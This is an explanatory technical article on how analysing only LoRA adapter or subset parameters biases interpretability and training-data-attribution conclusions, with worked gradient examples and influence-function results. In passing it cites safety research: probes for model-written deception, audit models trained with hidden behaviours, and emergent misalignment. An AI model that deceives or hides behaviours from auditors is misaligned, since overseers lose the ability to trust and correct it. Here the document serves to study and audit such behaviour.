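# How restricting analysis to adapter or subset parameters biases conclusions about model behaviour

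## What does it mean to analyse only part of a model, and why do researchers do it?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers trying to explain a model's behaviour seldom examine all of them. Instead, they compute gradients for some parameters, read the activity of one layer, or change a single weight matrix and observe the effect on the output. Researchers often use this restricted analysis to support claims about the whole model, such as that a behaviour is located in certain layers, that certain training examples caused it, or that the model does not have it. Whether these claims hold depends on what the omitted parts contribute.

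### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum to which every later block adds its output. The residual stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block processes each token position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are the neurons. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into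 a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

The vectors computed along the way are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the parameters stay fixed after training. Each block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so later layers can still use information that earlier layers added. This complicates localization claims, which are claims that a particular part of the model stores or produces a behaviour. For example, a researcher may find information at layer 20 only because layer 5 added it.

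Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. The gradient contains one derivative per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Each training step moves every trainable parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In full fine-tuning all parameters may change. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two small trainable matrices:

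W = W₀ + sBA

A and B together form the adapter. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The scaling factor s is fixed, and Hu and colleagues set it to α/r for a constant α. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in mid-sized models, has 16,777,216 entries. The two matrices of a rank-16 adapter, A and B, have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of the full matrix. A reduces the incoming vector of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into an output of 4,096. Whatever the training data, the update can therefore respond to at most 16 independent directions in the input and add at most 16 independent directions to the output. Over a whole model, the proportion of parameters trained depends on which matrices get an adapter. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026),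 in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, put rank-16 adapters on every linear projection in the attention and MLP blocks of a 400-million-parameter model and trained 8,114,176 adapter parameters, about 2% of the total.

LoRA reduces memory use more than it reduces computation. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps a gradient and two running averages for every trainable parameter. For the matrix above, that means about 50 million extra numbers under full fine-tuning and about 393,000 under LoRA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service, counts the multiplications for one N by N matrix. Full fine-tuning needs 3N², with N² each for computing the output, passing the gradient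 back to earlier layers, and computing the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA drops the last N² and adds 6NR for an adapter of rank R, so its total is slightly more than two thirds of that for full fine-tuning.

The computing power that training requires decides which experiments people run. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, needed eight H100 processors to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model in full, but only one much smaller GB10 to train an adapter for it. All the fine-tuning runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used LoRA on one processor, and a typical run took 20 to 75 minutes. Runs this small make it feasible to compare dozens of datasets. Researchers who use Thinking Machines' Tinker service have no choice, because it supports LoRA and not full fine-tuning, according to the company's *LoRA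 Primer*.

### Gradients, probes and edits

Researchers also restrict analysis after training to reduce computation and storage. The need is clearest for methods that use gradients, especially training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. A simple influence score multiplies the gradient for a training example by the gradient for the output, entry by entry, and sums the products. If the sum is large and positive, a training step on that example would also have made the output more likely. For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient has seven billion entries, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and the method needs a gradient for every candidate example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence through MLP parameters only.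 They note that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much computation as the pretraining. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) took gradients on LoRA parameters alone, which made each gradient less than 2% of its full size.

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a direction in activation space, that researchers train to read some property from the activations at one layer. Training it requires no gradient through the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers (above 90% for the best models) and fell slightly after that. Anyone who had probed only an early layer would have concluded that the information was missing. They also found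 many separate directions that encode deception, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others, so a single probe finds only one of many.

Localized edits change one part of a model, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a weight matrix. In rank-one fact editing, for instance, a researcher adds a rank-one matrix to the weights of an MLP layer so that the model gives a different answer about a single fact. Other interventions last only for one run of the model. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, and activation patching replaces some activations with those from a run on another prompt. Researchers use these methods mainly because none of them requires retraining the model.

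### Three meanings of "where"

When a paper reports where a behaviour "lives", it may mean where training changed the weights, where an intervention can alter the behaviour, or where the model computes it. People often infer one of these from another without justifying the step, but all three can differ, even in a network small enough to check by hand.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs such a network. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and h₂ is strongly connected to the output but is always zero.

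The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5. Suppose a researcher patches activity from the second run into the first, but only along the diagonal direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. A researcher who examined only h₁ and h₂ would seem to have excellent evidence that the signal passes through them, although the patch never changed h₃. The output changed because variation in the disconnected value, h₁, pushed the dormant value, h₂, away from zero.

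Suppose someone fine-tunes the network to output 3x and allows only the weight from the input to h₂ to change. Training raises that weight from 0 to 1, so the hidden values become (x, x, x) and the output becomes 2x + x. The entire weight difference, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, is at h₂. Yet the network computes 3x from h₂ and h₃ together, and it depends on an output weight of 2 that was there before fine-tuning. If all six weights had been free to change, the first gradient step would also have changed the weights into and out of h₃, so the location of the change depended on which weights the experimenter allowed to change.

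Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates of their toy network's hidden layer gives the diagonal direction the role that h₃ has here, so the distinction is partly one of labelling. This objection is much weaker for a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". Patching one direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching that layer's entire activation, which includes the direction, increased the preference by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites these two figures as a case in which the success of an intervention at a site does not match the effect of patching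 the whole site.

Fine-tuned models of a realistic size show a similar separation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, then tested whether the model could describe its own attitude to risk. An adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer between about 20 and 30 worked as well as adapters on all layers, and layer 22 worked best. The vectors that the adapter added on different tokens, including tokens from an unrelated passage, nearly all lay along one line, so the adapter was in effect adding a constant steering vector. Wang and colleagues propose what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the base model already represents the concept of risk and has circuits that use it, and the adapter merely pushes activations towards that representation. If they are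 right, training changed layer 22 rather than a nearby layer because the researchers put the adapter there, and much of the computation happens in later weights that training never altered.

Being able to read a property from a model's activations does not identify a single place to control it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction that encodes the language of a text could also switch the language of the output, but the best layer for doing so varied with the model, its size and the pair of languages. Removing the direction did not fully erase the model's representation of language. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between reading and control on 3,000 factual and reasoning items. In the main experiment, the best direction moved the answer as intended for 13.1% of items, against 9.5% for a random direction. Measures of how cleanly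 the activations separated the right answer from the wrong one added little to predictions of where steering would work. Trying the intervention at low strength predicted this far better. This evidence suggests that the way to find out whether a behaviour can be controlled at a given site is to try it, but success does not show where the model normally computes that behaviour.

### Adapter-trained models and fully trained models

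Two situations call for different questions, although papers describe both as looking at "the adapter" or "a subset of parameters".

Sometimes the model was fine-tuned only through an adapter, and the researcher studies that adapter. The weight difference is then exactly sBA, so the analysis covers every weight that training changed. The central question is whether its conclusions also hold for full fine-tuning, that is, whether full fine-tuning on the same data would have produced the same behaviour by the same means. Much safety research depends on the answer, because it relies on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known and usually undesirable behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours as a test for auditors, and all of them acquired those behaviours through LoRA adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found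 a large difference between the two training methods when they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in general. On one dataset of insecure computer code, the adapter produced this effect in their 32-billion-parameter model and full fine-tuning produced almost none of it.

In the other situation, training was free to change every parameter, and the researcher analyses only a subset afterwards. The weight difference may have any rank and extend over every matrix in the model, so the omitted parameters or layers could contribute enough to change the conclusion. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out attention "probably misses some patterns of influence", and they defend the choice partly by noting that MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters. That is a reasonable argument about compute, but it doesn't establish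 how much of the effect the MLPs account for.

Both questions apply to some studies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their contributions in three LoRA fine-tunes of a three-billion-parameter model, and three of the top five head locations are shared by all the fine-tunes. Extending this result to misaligned models in general would require knowing that full fine-tuning leads to the same heads and that the MLP blocks, which the ranking leaves out, do not account for most of the effect.

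## What does a gradient on adapter parameters leave out?

The adapter gradient for a weight matrix depends on the data only through the full gradient for that matrix, so we can derive exactly what it keeps of the full gradient. An adapted matrix has the form W = W₀ + sBA, and its full gradient G is a matrix of the same shape as W. If W changes by a small matrix dW, the loss changes by ⟨G, dW⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the same sum of entry-by-entry products that gives a simple influence score.

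An adapter can change W only through B or A. A small change dB alters W by s dB A, so it alters the loss by ⟨G, s dB A⟩, which equals ⟨sGAᵀ, dB⟩, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Whatever multiplies dB in that expression is the gradient for B. The same step for A completes the pair:

gradient for B = sGAᵀ

gradient for A = sBᵀG

*LoRA-Pro* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) derives these formulas to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the first formula reduces each row of G from 4,096 numbers to 16, and the second does the same to each column.

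B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero at the start of training, whatever the data. Ranking adapter parameters by gradient size at that point therefore puts every entry of A at the bottom. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) points out that this confounds comparisons between gradient-based and random selection of parameters to update, because gradient-based selection is limited to B while random selection draws from both matrices.

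A full influence score is a sum over all the model's weight matrices, and restricting it to adapters drops the terms for every matrix without one, however large those terms are. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, estimated how much squared gradient an adapter would receive at each of the 252 attention and MLP projections in Qwen3-8B. The second MLP matrix in layer 6 alone accounted for 14.7% to 18.2% of the total on an instruction-following dataset. Their measure gives the second MLP matrix in each layer a third of the weight of the other matrices, for a reason explained below. With equal weights, the layer 6 matrix would hold roughly a third of the squared full gradient, and an adapter placed only on attention would miss all of it. A large gradient does not guarantee a large share of every influence score, because the products for a particular pair of examples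 may cancel, but there is no reason to assume that the missing terms are small.

### A sign reversal

The restriction can change the answer even for a single matrix that does have an adapter. Take a 2 by 2 matrix with s = 1, A = [1 0] and B = 0. A training example p and an output of interest q have these full gradients, written row by row:

G_p = [[1, 3], [0, 0]]

G_q = [[1, −3], [0, 0]]

Training on p makes q worse when W is updated directly. The full inner product is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, so a gradient step of size η on p, which changes W by −ηG_p, raises the loss on q by 8η. With the adapter, the gradient for B is (1, 0) for both p and q, and the gradient for A is zero. The inner product is +1, so a step of the same size on p lowers the loss on q by η.

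| What is trained | Gradient for p | Gradient for q | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of W | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1, −3, 0, 0 | −8 |
| B, with A = [1 0] | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | +1 |
| B, with A = [0 1] | 3, 0 | −3, 0 | −9 |

The two examples' gradients agree slightly on the first input coordinate and disagree strongly on the second. The adapter with A = [1 0] responds only to the first coordinate and gives 1. An adapter with A = [0 1] responds only to the second and gives −9, and the two values sum to the full −8.

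Some attribution methods use the cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients so that examples with large gradients do not dominate. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small encoder to predict influence rankings, follows LESS in using the cosine between gradients on LoRA parameters as its ground truth. Here the cosine makes matters worse, since it is −0.8 for the full gradients and +1 for the adapter gradients.

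### When A is random

In practice A starts with random entries rather than a hand-picked row, which helps considerably. While B is zero, the adapter inner product is s²⟨G_pAᵀ, G_qAᵀ⟩, which depends on A only through AᵀA. If the entries of A are independent with mean zero and variance 1/r, AᵀA equals the identity on average over random draws, so the adapter inner product equals the full one on average (for s = 1). The adapter gradient is then a random sketch, a compressed copy of the full gradient that preserves inner products in expectation.

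Any single draw is noisy. In the example, a rank-1 adapter with normally distributed entries gives −8 on average, but the standard deviation across draws is 12.8, and about one draw in five has the wrong sign. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. If the same gradients were part of a wide matrix whose other entries were zero, a rank-16 adapter would have a standard deviation of 3.2.

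*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) proves a bound on this noise. For a single token position, the full gradient is the product of the layer's input x and an error signal at its output, so the inner product of two gradients is the inner product of the error signals times that of the inputs. The adapter replaces x with Ax and leaves the error signals unchanged. Given N examples, the probability that the inner product for at least one pair is off by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible value is at most 4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4).

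At ordinary ranks, this bound guarantees very little. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, limiting the error to half the maximum requires a rank of about 580. Limiting it to a tenth requires about 8,100, more than the full width of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, which has to cover the worst of a million pairs. On six text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, the paper compared a predictor built from full inner products with one built from adapter inner products, and their scores were always within four points. This suggests that the adapter preserves the overall signal, but a classifier combines many comparisons, so it can stay accurate despite errors that would change how individual training examples rank.

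*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions about the gradients, that the same noise makes training with a frozen Gaussian A differentially private. This means that the result reveals little about any one training example, which is the information attribution is meant to recover.

The usual initialisation also has the wrong scale. It draws the entries of A uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the matrix, and Zhang and colleagues show that AᵀA then averages r/(3d) times the identity. For one matrix this only multiplies every score by a constant, but it changes the relative weight of matrices with different widths. In Qwen3-8B the second MLP matrix of each layer takes 12,288 inputs and the other projections take 4,096, so the second MLP matrix gets on average a third of the weight of the others,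 as mentioned above. Suppose these wide matrices contribute −2 to a full influence score and the rest contribute +1. The full score is −1, but the adapter score is on average proportional to 1 − 2/3, which is positive. This error is easy to correct because the researcher knows each width and can divide by r/(3d).

### When A is fixed or trained

A sketch is unbiased over repeated draws of A, but a study that uses one adapter has only one draw, so the error for a given pair of examples is fixed. If many training examples depend on a direction that A suppresses, the analysis will misjudge them all in the same way, and adding more examples will not average out the error. Repeating the calculation with several independent adapters would expose the problem.

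The averaging argument fails altogether when A depends on the data. *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) describes LoRA as compressing each full gradient through AᵀA, with a quality that depends on whether a random A happens to preserve the dominant directions. The proposed method instead accumulates full gradients over 64 trial steps and sets the adapter's starting values from their main directions. This is sensible for training, but it makes the attribution score favour whatever dominated those 64 steps and lose gradients that point elsewhere, such as those from a small group of unusual examples.

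Ordinary training also makes A depend on the data, though perhaps not by much. Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Done RITE* that the norm of B changed considerably during training with existing optimizers, while the norm of A barely moved. As B grows, the gradient for A becomes nonzero, whereas the sketch argument takes it to be zero. That argument also assumes that the model's gradients hardly change during fine-tuning. According to *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024), this assumption mainly suits fine-tuning on a few examples, and even then it fails for some tasks.

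A researcher short of memory can compress the gradients of every layer instead of using only adapter gradients. *Traceprop* (2026) does this with random matrices, which keeps its inner products unbiased. It projects the input and output sides of each gradient separately, which avoids a single projection matrix that would take tens of gigabytes for a model with one billion parameters. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) notes that squaring an inner product of compressed gradients gives an answer that is too large on average, so it multiplies estimates from two independent compressions instead.

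### Directions outside the tangent space

After the first step B is no longer zero, and the adapter can move W in more ways. Small changes dA and dB now move W by s(B dA + dB A). All matrices of this form make up the adapter's tangent space at its current values. While B is zero, this space contains only matrices of the form XA, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. For rank 16 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the tangent space has 65,536 dimensions while B is zero and 130,816 once both A and B have full rank. The larger figure is about 0.8% of the full matrix's dimensions, but real gradients are far from evenly spread over these, so the adapter may capture much more than 0.8% of a gradient, or less.

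Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, split the full gradient into a part inside the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. Let P_B be the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of B, and P_A the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of A. The part outside the tangent space, which they call the normal gradient, is

G⊥ = (I − P_B) G (I − P_A)

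and the part inside, G∥, is the remainder. The two parts are perpendicular, so a full inner product is the sum of an inside term and an outside term. In the example with A = [1 0] and B = 0, the inside term is +1 and the outside term is −9.

An ordinary adapter step also distorts G∥. Gradient descent on A and B changes W in proportion to BBᵀG + GAᵀA, which lies in the tangent space, but BBᵀ and AᵀA scale some directions more than others. LoRA-Pro corrects this by adjusting the gradients for A and B so that the resulting change in W is G∥, the closest achievable approximation to the full gradient G. The adjustment requires only A, B and their ordinary gradients, so when A and B have full rank, G∥ can be recovered without computing G.

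G⊥ cannot be recovered this way, so GDLoRA, the method Ouyang and colleagues propose, reconstructs G from the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. It then extracts G⊥ and applies it directly to the base weights, while the adapter trains as usual.

Results from the two methods suggest that both kinds of loss matter for training. When Wang, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at rank 8, correcting the distortion raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 42.1% to 57.6%, close to the 59.4% from full fine-tuning. On the HumanEval coding test, it raised accuracy only from 14.8% to 23.0%, against 35.3% for full fine-tuning. With Llama-3-8B, GDLoRA raised the average over six mathematics tests from 67.5% to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for full fine-tuning. In an ablation on a smaller model, RoBERTa-Base, applying G⊥ to the base weights raised the average language-understanding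 score by 1.8 points, whereas applying G∥ there lowered it. So the directions that an adapter cannot reach contain useful signal. However, these experiments measured task performance and did not test influence scores directly. The tangent space also changes at every training step, so an adapter may later reach a direction that it cannot reach now.

### One model, many adapter gradients

Multiply A by a constant c and divide B by c. The product BA is unchanged, so the model gives the same output for every input. But the gradient for B, sGAᵀ, is now c times as large, and the gradient for A, sBᵀG, is c times smaller. The adapter inner product becomes

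s²(c²⟨G_pAᵀ, G_qAᵀ⟩ + ⟨BᵀG_p, BᵀG_q⟩/c²)

Later in training, B in the same example might be the column (1, 0). If G_p and G_q keep their earlier values, the first inner product is +1 and the second is −8, so the score is −7. With c = 2, the score is 4 − 2 = +2. The cosine also changes sign, from −0.64 to +0.31. With this B, both gradients lie entirely inside the tangent space, so no direction is missing this time, and the sign depends only on how the adapter divides its size between A and B.

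Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that if each component can be rescaled independently without changing the model's function, and all the gradients involved are nonzero, then any ranking of the components by gradient size can be produced by choosing suitable scales. Kim also tested six trained LoRA adapters, three on DistilBERT and three on RoBERTa. Rescaling changed no predictions, but the sets of 12 rank components with the largest gradients before and after rescaling had a median overlap of only 42% for the DistilBERT adapters and 33% for the RoBERTa ones. Rescaling A and B to equal norms before taking gradients restored complete agreement. Kim chose the scales to test the method, so these figures show how badly a ranking can fail, and the usual error may be much smaller.

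Balancing the norms does not solve the more general problem. Replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix R, also leaves the model unchanged, but it mixes the rank components, so "component 5" has no fixed meaning. Kim derives a score that this replacement does not change, and it equals the length of G∥. Inner products between projected gradients do not change either, because the projections depend only on the spaces that A and B span. In the example, the inner product is −8 for every c. Another safe option is to use the product BA itself, as *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) does when it compares fine-tuned checkpoints.

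Full gradients have a similar problem. Scaling up an attention head's query weights and scaling down its key weights by the same factor leaves the head's behaviour unchanged but alters its gradients. In 66 tests of this rescaling on fully trained classifiers, Kim found a median overlap of only one in three among the top three heads. The tests used scales from 0.125 to 10, whereas balancing the weights in eight public models required scales only between 0.84 and 1.08. Even so, the full gradient is not a neutral standard for judging the adapter gradient, because it describes what full fine-tuning would do from the weights as stored.

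### When the adapter gradient is the right one

If a model was trained only through this adapter, the adapter gradient is the correct one for questions about that training run, which answers much of the criticism above. Wang, Liang and colleagues show that under LoRA a small step changes the loss by ⟨gradient for A, dA⟩ + ⟨gradient for B, dB⟩, with no further term. In the first example, training on p through the adapter lowers the loss on q. A researcher who reported −8 would be describing a step that the training run never took, and would wrongly conclude that p had harmed q.

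The reply also answers part of the rescaling objection. Yen and colleagues show that rescaling A and B changes the next update to W under both gradient descent and Adam. The scale of the factors during training is therefore a property of the run, and the right factors to analyse are the ones the optimizer used. Rebalancing or refactorising the adapter afterwards leaves the model unchanged, but the new factors no longer reflect how it was trained.

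The adapter gradient must also come from the right point in the run. In the examples above, the score for p and q is +1 when B is zero and −7 when B is (1, 0), although the full gradients are the same in both cases. A score computed from the final adapter may therefore have the wrong sign for an example the model saw early in training. The optimizer matters too, because Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. To predict how an Adam step on p changes the loss on q, a researcher has to take the inner product of q's gradient with that rescaled step.

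This reply does not justify using an adapter that had no part in producing the behaviour. Researchers sometimes attach one to a pretrained or fully fine-tuned model only to reduce the storage that gradients need. The adapter gradient is then exact only for a hypothetical run in which that adapter was trained. Using it to explain the model's actual training requires measurements showing that it ranks examples in much the same way as the gradient on the parameters that were actually trained. The reply also does not cover full fine-tuning on the same data, which can change the weights differently than adapter training does.

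## Does using only some parameters change which training examples are blamed?

Researchers can measure whether a partial gradient ranks training examples in the same order as the full one. The results so far depend on which parameters they leave out and how they use the ranking. A ranking with many errors can still be good enough for choosing 5,000 examples to train on, but not for identifying the one document behind a harmful answer.

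### Influence as a sum over layers

An influence function estimates how the loss on an output q would change if training had given slightly more weight to an example p. Suppose training has minimised the average loss J over all the parameters. Adding ε times the loss on p moves the minimum. At the new minimum the gradient of the combined loss is zero, and close to the old one the gradient of J is roughly H times the change in the parameters, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The parameters therefore move by −εH⁻¹g_p, and the loss on q falls by ε times

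influence(p, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_p

where g_p and g_q are the gradients for p and q. As with the simple inner product, a positive score means that p helps q. The factor H⁻¹ shrinks directions in which J curves steeply, since even a small move there costs a lot on the rest of the training data.

H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody computes it for a large language model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each weight matrix separately, which turns the score into a sum over layers:

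influence(p, q) ≈ Σ_ℓ g_{q,ℓ}ᵀ (H_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ g_{p,ℓ}

Here H_ℓ is the approximate Hessian for layer ℓ, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. TracIn, a cheaper method from 2020, is first-order, meaning that it uses gradients but no curvature. It adds up inner products over saved checkpoints c of the training run, weighted by the learning rate η_c:

TracIn(p, q) = Σ_c η_c Σ_ℓ ⟨g_{p,ℓ}, g_{q,ℓ}⟩

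In both sums, dropping a layer removes its term and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose document A contributes +5 through attention and −1 through the MLPs, while document B contributes −2 and +3. The full scores are +4 for A and +1 for B. An analysis of the MLPs alone ranks B first and implies that A made the output less likely.

The gradient lengths in a cosine score's denominator depend on every layer included. Dropping a layer therefore removes that layer's contribution and rescales those of the remaining layers, by a different factor for each example.

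The exact influence function also has cross terms between layers. Suppose a model has two parameters in different layers, with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and that p has the gradient (1, 0) and q the gradient (0, 1). The layerwise sum is 0 because the two gradients have no layer in common. The exact score is −1/3 because extra training on p shifts the first parameter and the second then moves to compensate. Inverting only the part of H that belongs to the chosen layers estimates what retraining would do if every other parameter stayed fixed.

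Grosse and colleagues also computed influence scores for a 52-billion-parameter model using only the lower, middle or upper third of its layers. On average, influence was spread about evenly across layers, so no third could represent the total, and each third ranked different training texts highest. For one query, the model completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top text from the upper third explained India's consumer price index, and the one from the lower third reported US consumer prices for July 2018. The top text from the middle third was a general list of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and personal income. An auditor who used only the upper or lower third might conclude that the model had learned the phrase from texts that repeat it. The result from the middle third suggests that the model drew more broadly on economic writing.

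### What current methods leave out

Several recent methods look only at LoRA parameters. *Influcoder* uses LoRA gradients as its ground truth and also excludes the output layer and vocabulary embeddings as too noisy. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) studies fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training. Working only with the drift in LoRA parameters, it fine-tunes on harmful data, subtracts the starting weights to get a "danger" direction, and uses such directions to score the risk of each training example. As with any adapter-only analysis, its scores may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

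Which matrices get an adapter can matter as much as whether LoRA is used. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) attributes undesirable behaviour to training data, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Its LoRA models have rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. A score computed from these adapters' gradients includes no MLP terms, whereas Grosse and colleagues kept only MLP terms.

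*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also traces safety degradation back to training data. To save storage, it compresses each document's gradient to 64 numbers per layer, instead of the 1,024 that the projected gradient matrix would need. It scores each document by how closely its gradient aligns with those of a target set.

### The dispute over embeddings and middle layers

In 2022 the usual shortcut was to compute influence from the last layer only. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argued that this was close to the worst choice. Many training examples use the same last-layer features, so their gradients there can be large and opposed. The gradient steps then cancel and the parameters barely move, yet every example still gets a large score. The paper measured this cancellation by dividing the total size of the individual gradient steps by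 the distance the parameters moved. In a small text classifier, the 102 bias parameters received slightly more total gradient than the thousands of weights did, but moved only about a sixth as far.

They recommended using the word embeddings, where cancellation was lowest. The gradient of an embedding depends on context because it passes back through all the higher layers, even though the embedding itself holds no information about context. For the word "not", the inner product of embedding gradients was 0.34 between two sentence pairs that used it in the same way and had the same label. It was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one sentence used "not" in the phrase "not only".

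In their main test, Yeh and colleagues took 40 test comments from a toxicity dataset. For each one, they removed the 10 to 100 highest-scoring of 50,000 training comments and retrained a small BERT model ten times for each number removed. The model's prediction for the correct class fell by 0.100 on average when they scored the training comments with embedding gradients, and by 0.013 when they used last-layer gradients. On news topics, the falls were 0.166 and 0.021. This is good evidence against using the last layer, but the BERT experiments did not test the layers in between. Yeh and colleagues also limited their finding about the last layer to classifiers trained in full, and noted that it might not hold for models that generate text.

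Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested more layers on larger models. They took eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the labels. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on this data. For each model, they computed influence separately from the embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head. They removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, which would include every flipped label if the scores ranked them perfectly. They then retrained the models and measured test accuracy, repeating the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

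Embeddings did show the least cancellation, but the amount of cancellation hardly predicted how well a layer worked. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3. Vitel and Chhabra also proved that including weights with high cancellation can separate a mislabelled example from a clean one more clearly. This is because the two examples can push a weight in opposite directions, which leaves the weight where it is, and the difference in direction distinguishes them.

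They concluded that middle attention layers are usually better. The table gives their results for TracIn, the method Yeh and colleagues used. Each number is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which that group of parameters gave the more accurate retrained model.

| Parameters used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
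| Attention, first quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Attention, second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Attention, third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attention, last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The TracIn results support much of the older advice. The head was worst or joint worst in every model, and embeddings were best in RoBERTa. A variant that uses only the ten words with the largest gradients in each training example scored 0.58 on Mistral, close to the best attention group. The evidence for middle layers comes more from DataInf, a method that approximates the inverse Hessian. With DataInf, the second quarter of layers was best on Llama and Mistral, the first three quarters scored almost the same on Qwen, and the last quarter was best on RoBERTa. On Llama, no method beat removing examples at random,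 so the Llama ranking compares filters that did not work.

The classification head's poor performance also depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging over validation examples lets a few very large scores dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead tried a voting rule that gives points to the training examples ranked lowest for each validation example. With voting, TracIn on the classification head rose from twelfth to first among the configurations for Mistral, and from tenth to second for RoBERTa. So a layer may appear to contain little information about influence only because the scores were averaged.

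Both papers retrained models, which gives stronger evidence than agreement between two scores. Yeh and colleagues removed at most 0.2% of the toxicity data to change one prediction, whereas Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% to improve overall accuracy. A ranking could therefore do well on Vitel and Chhabra's test while misplacing most individual examples.

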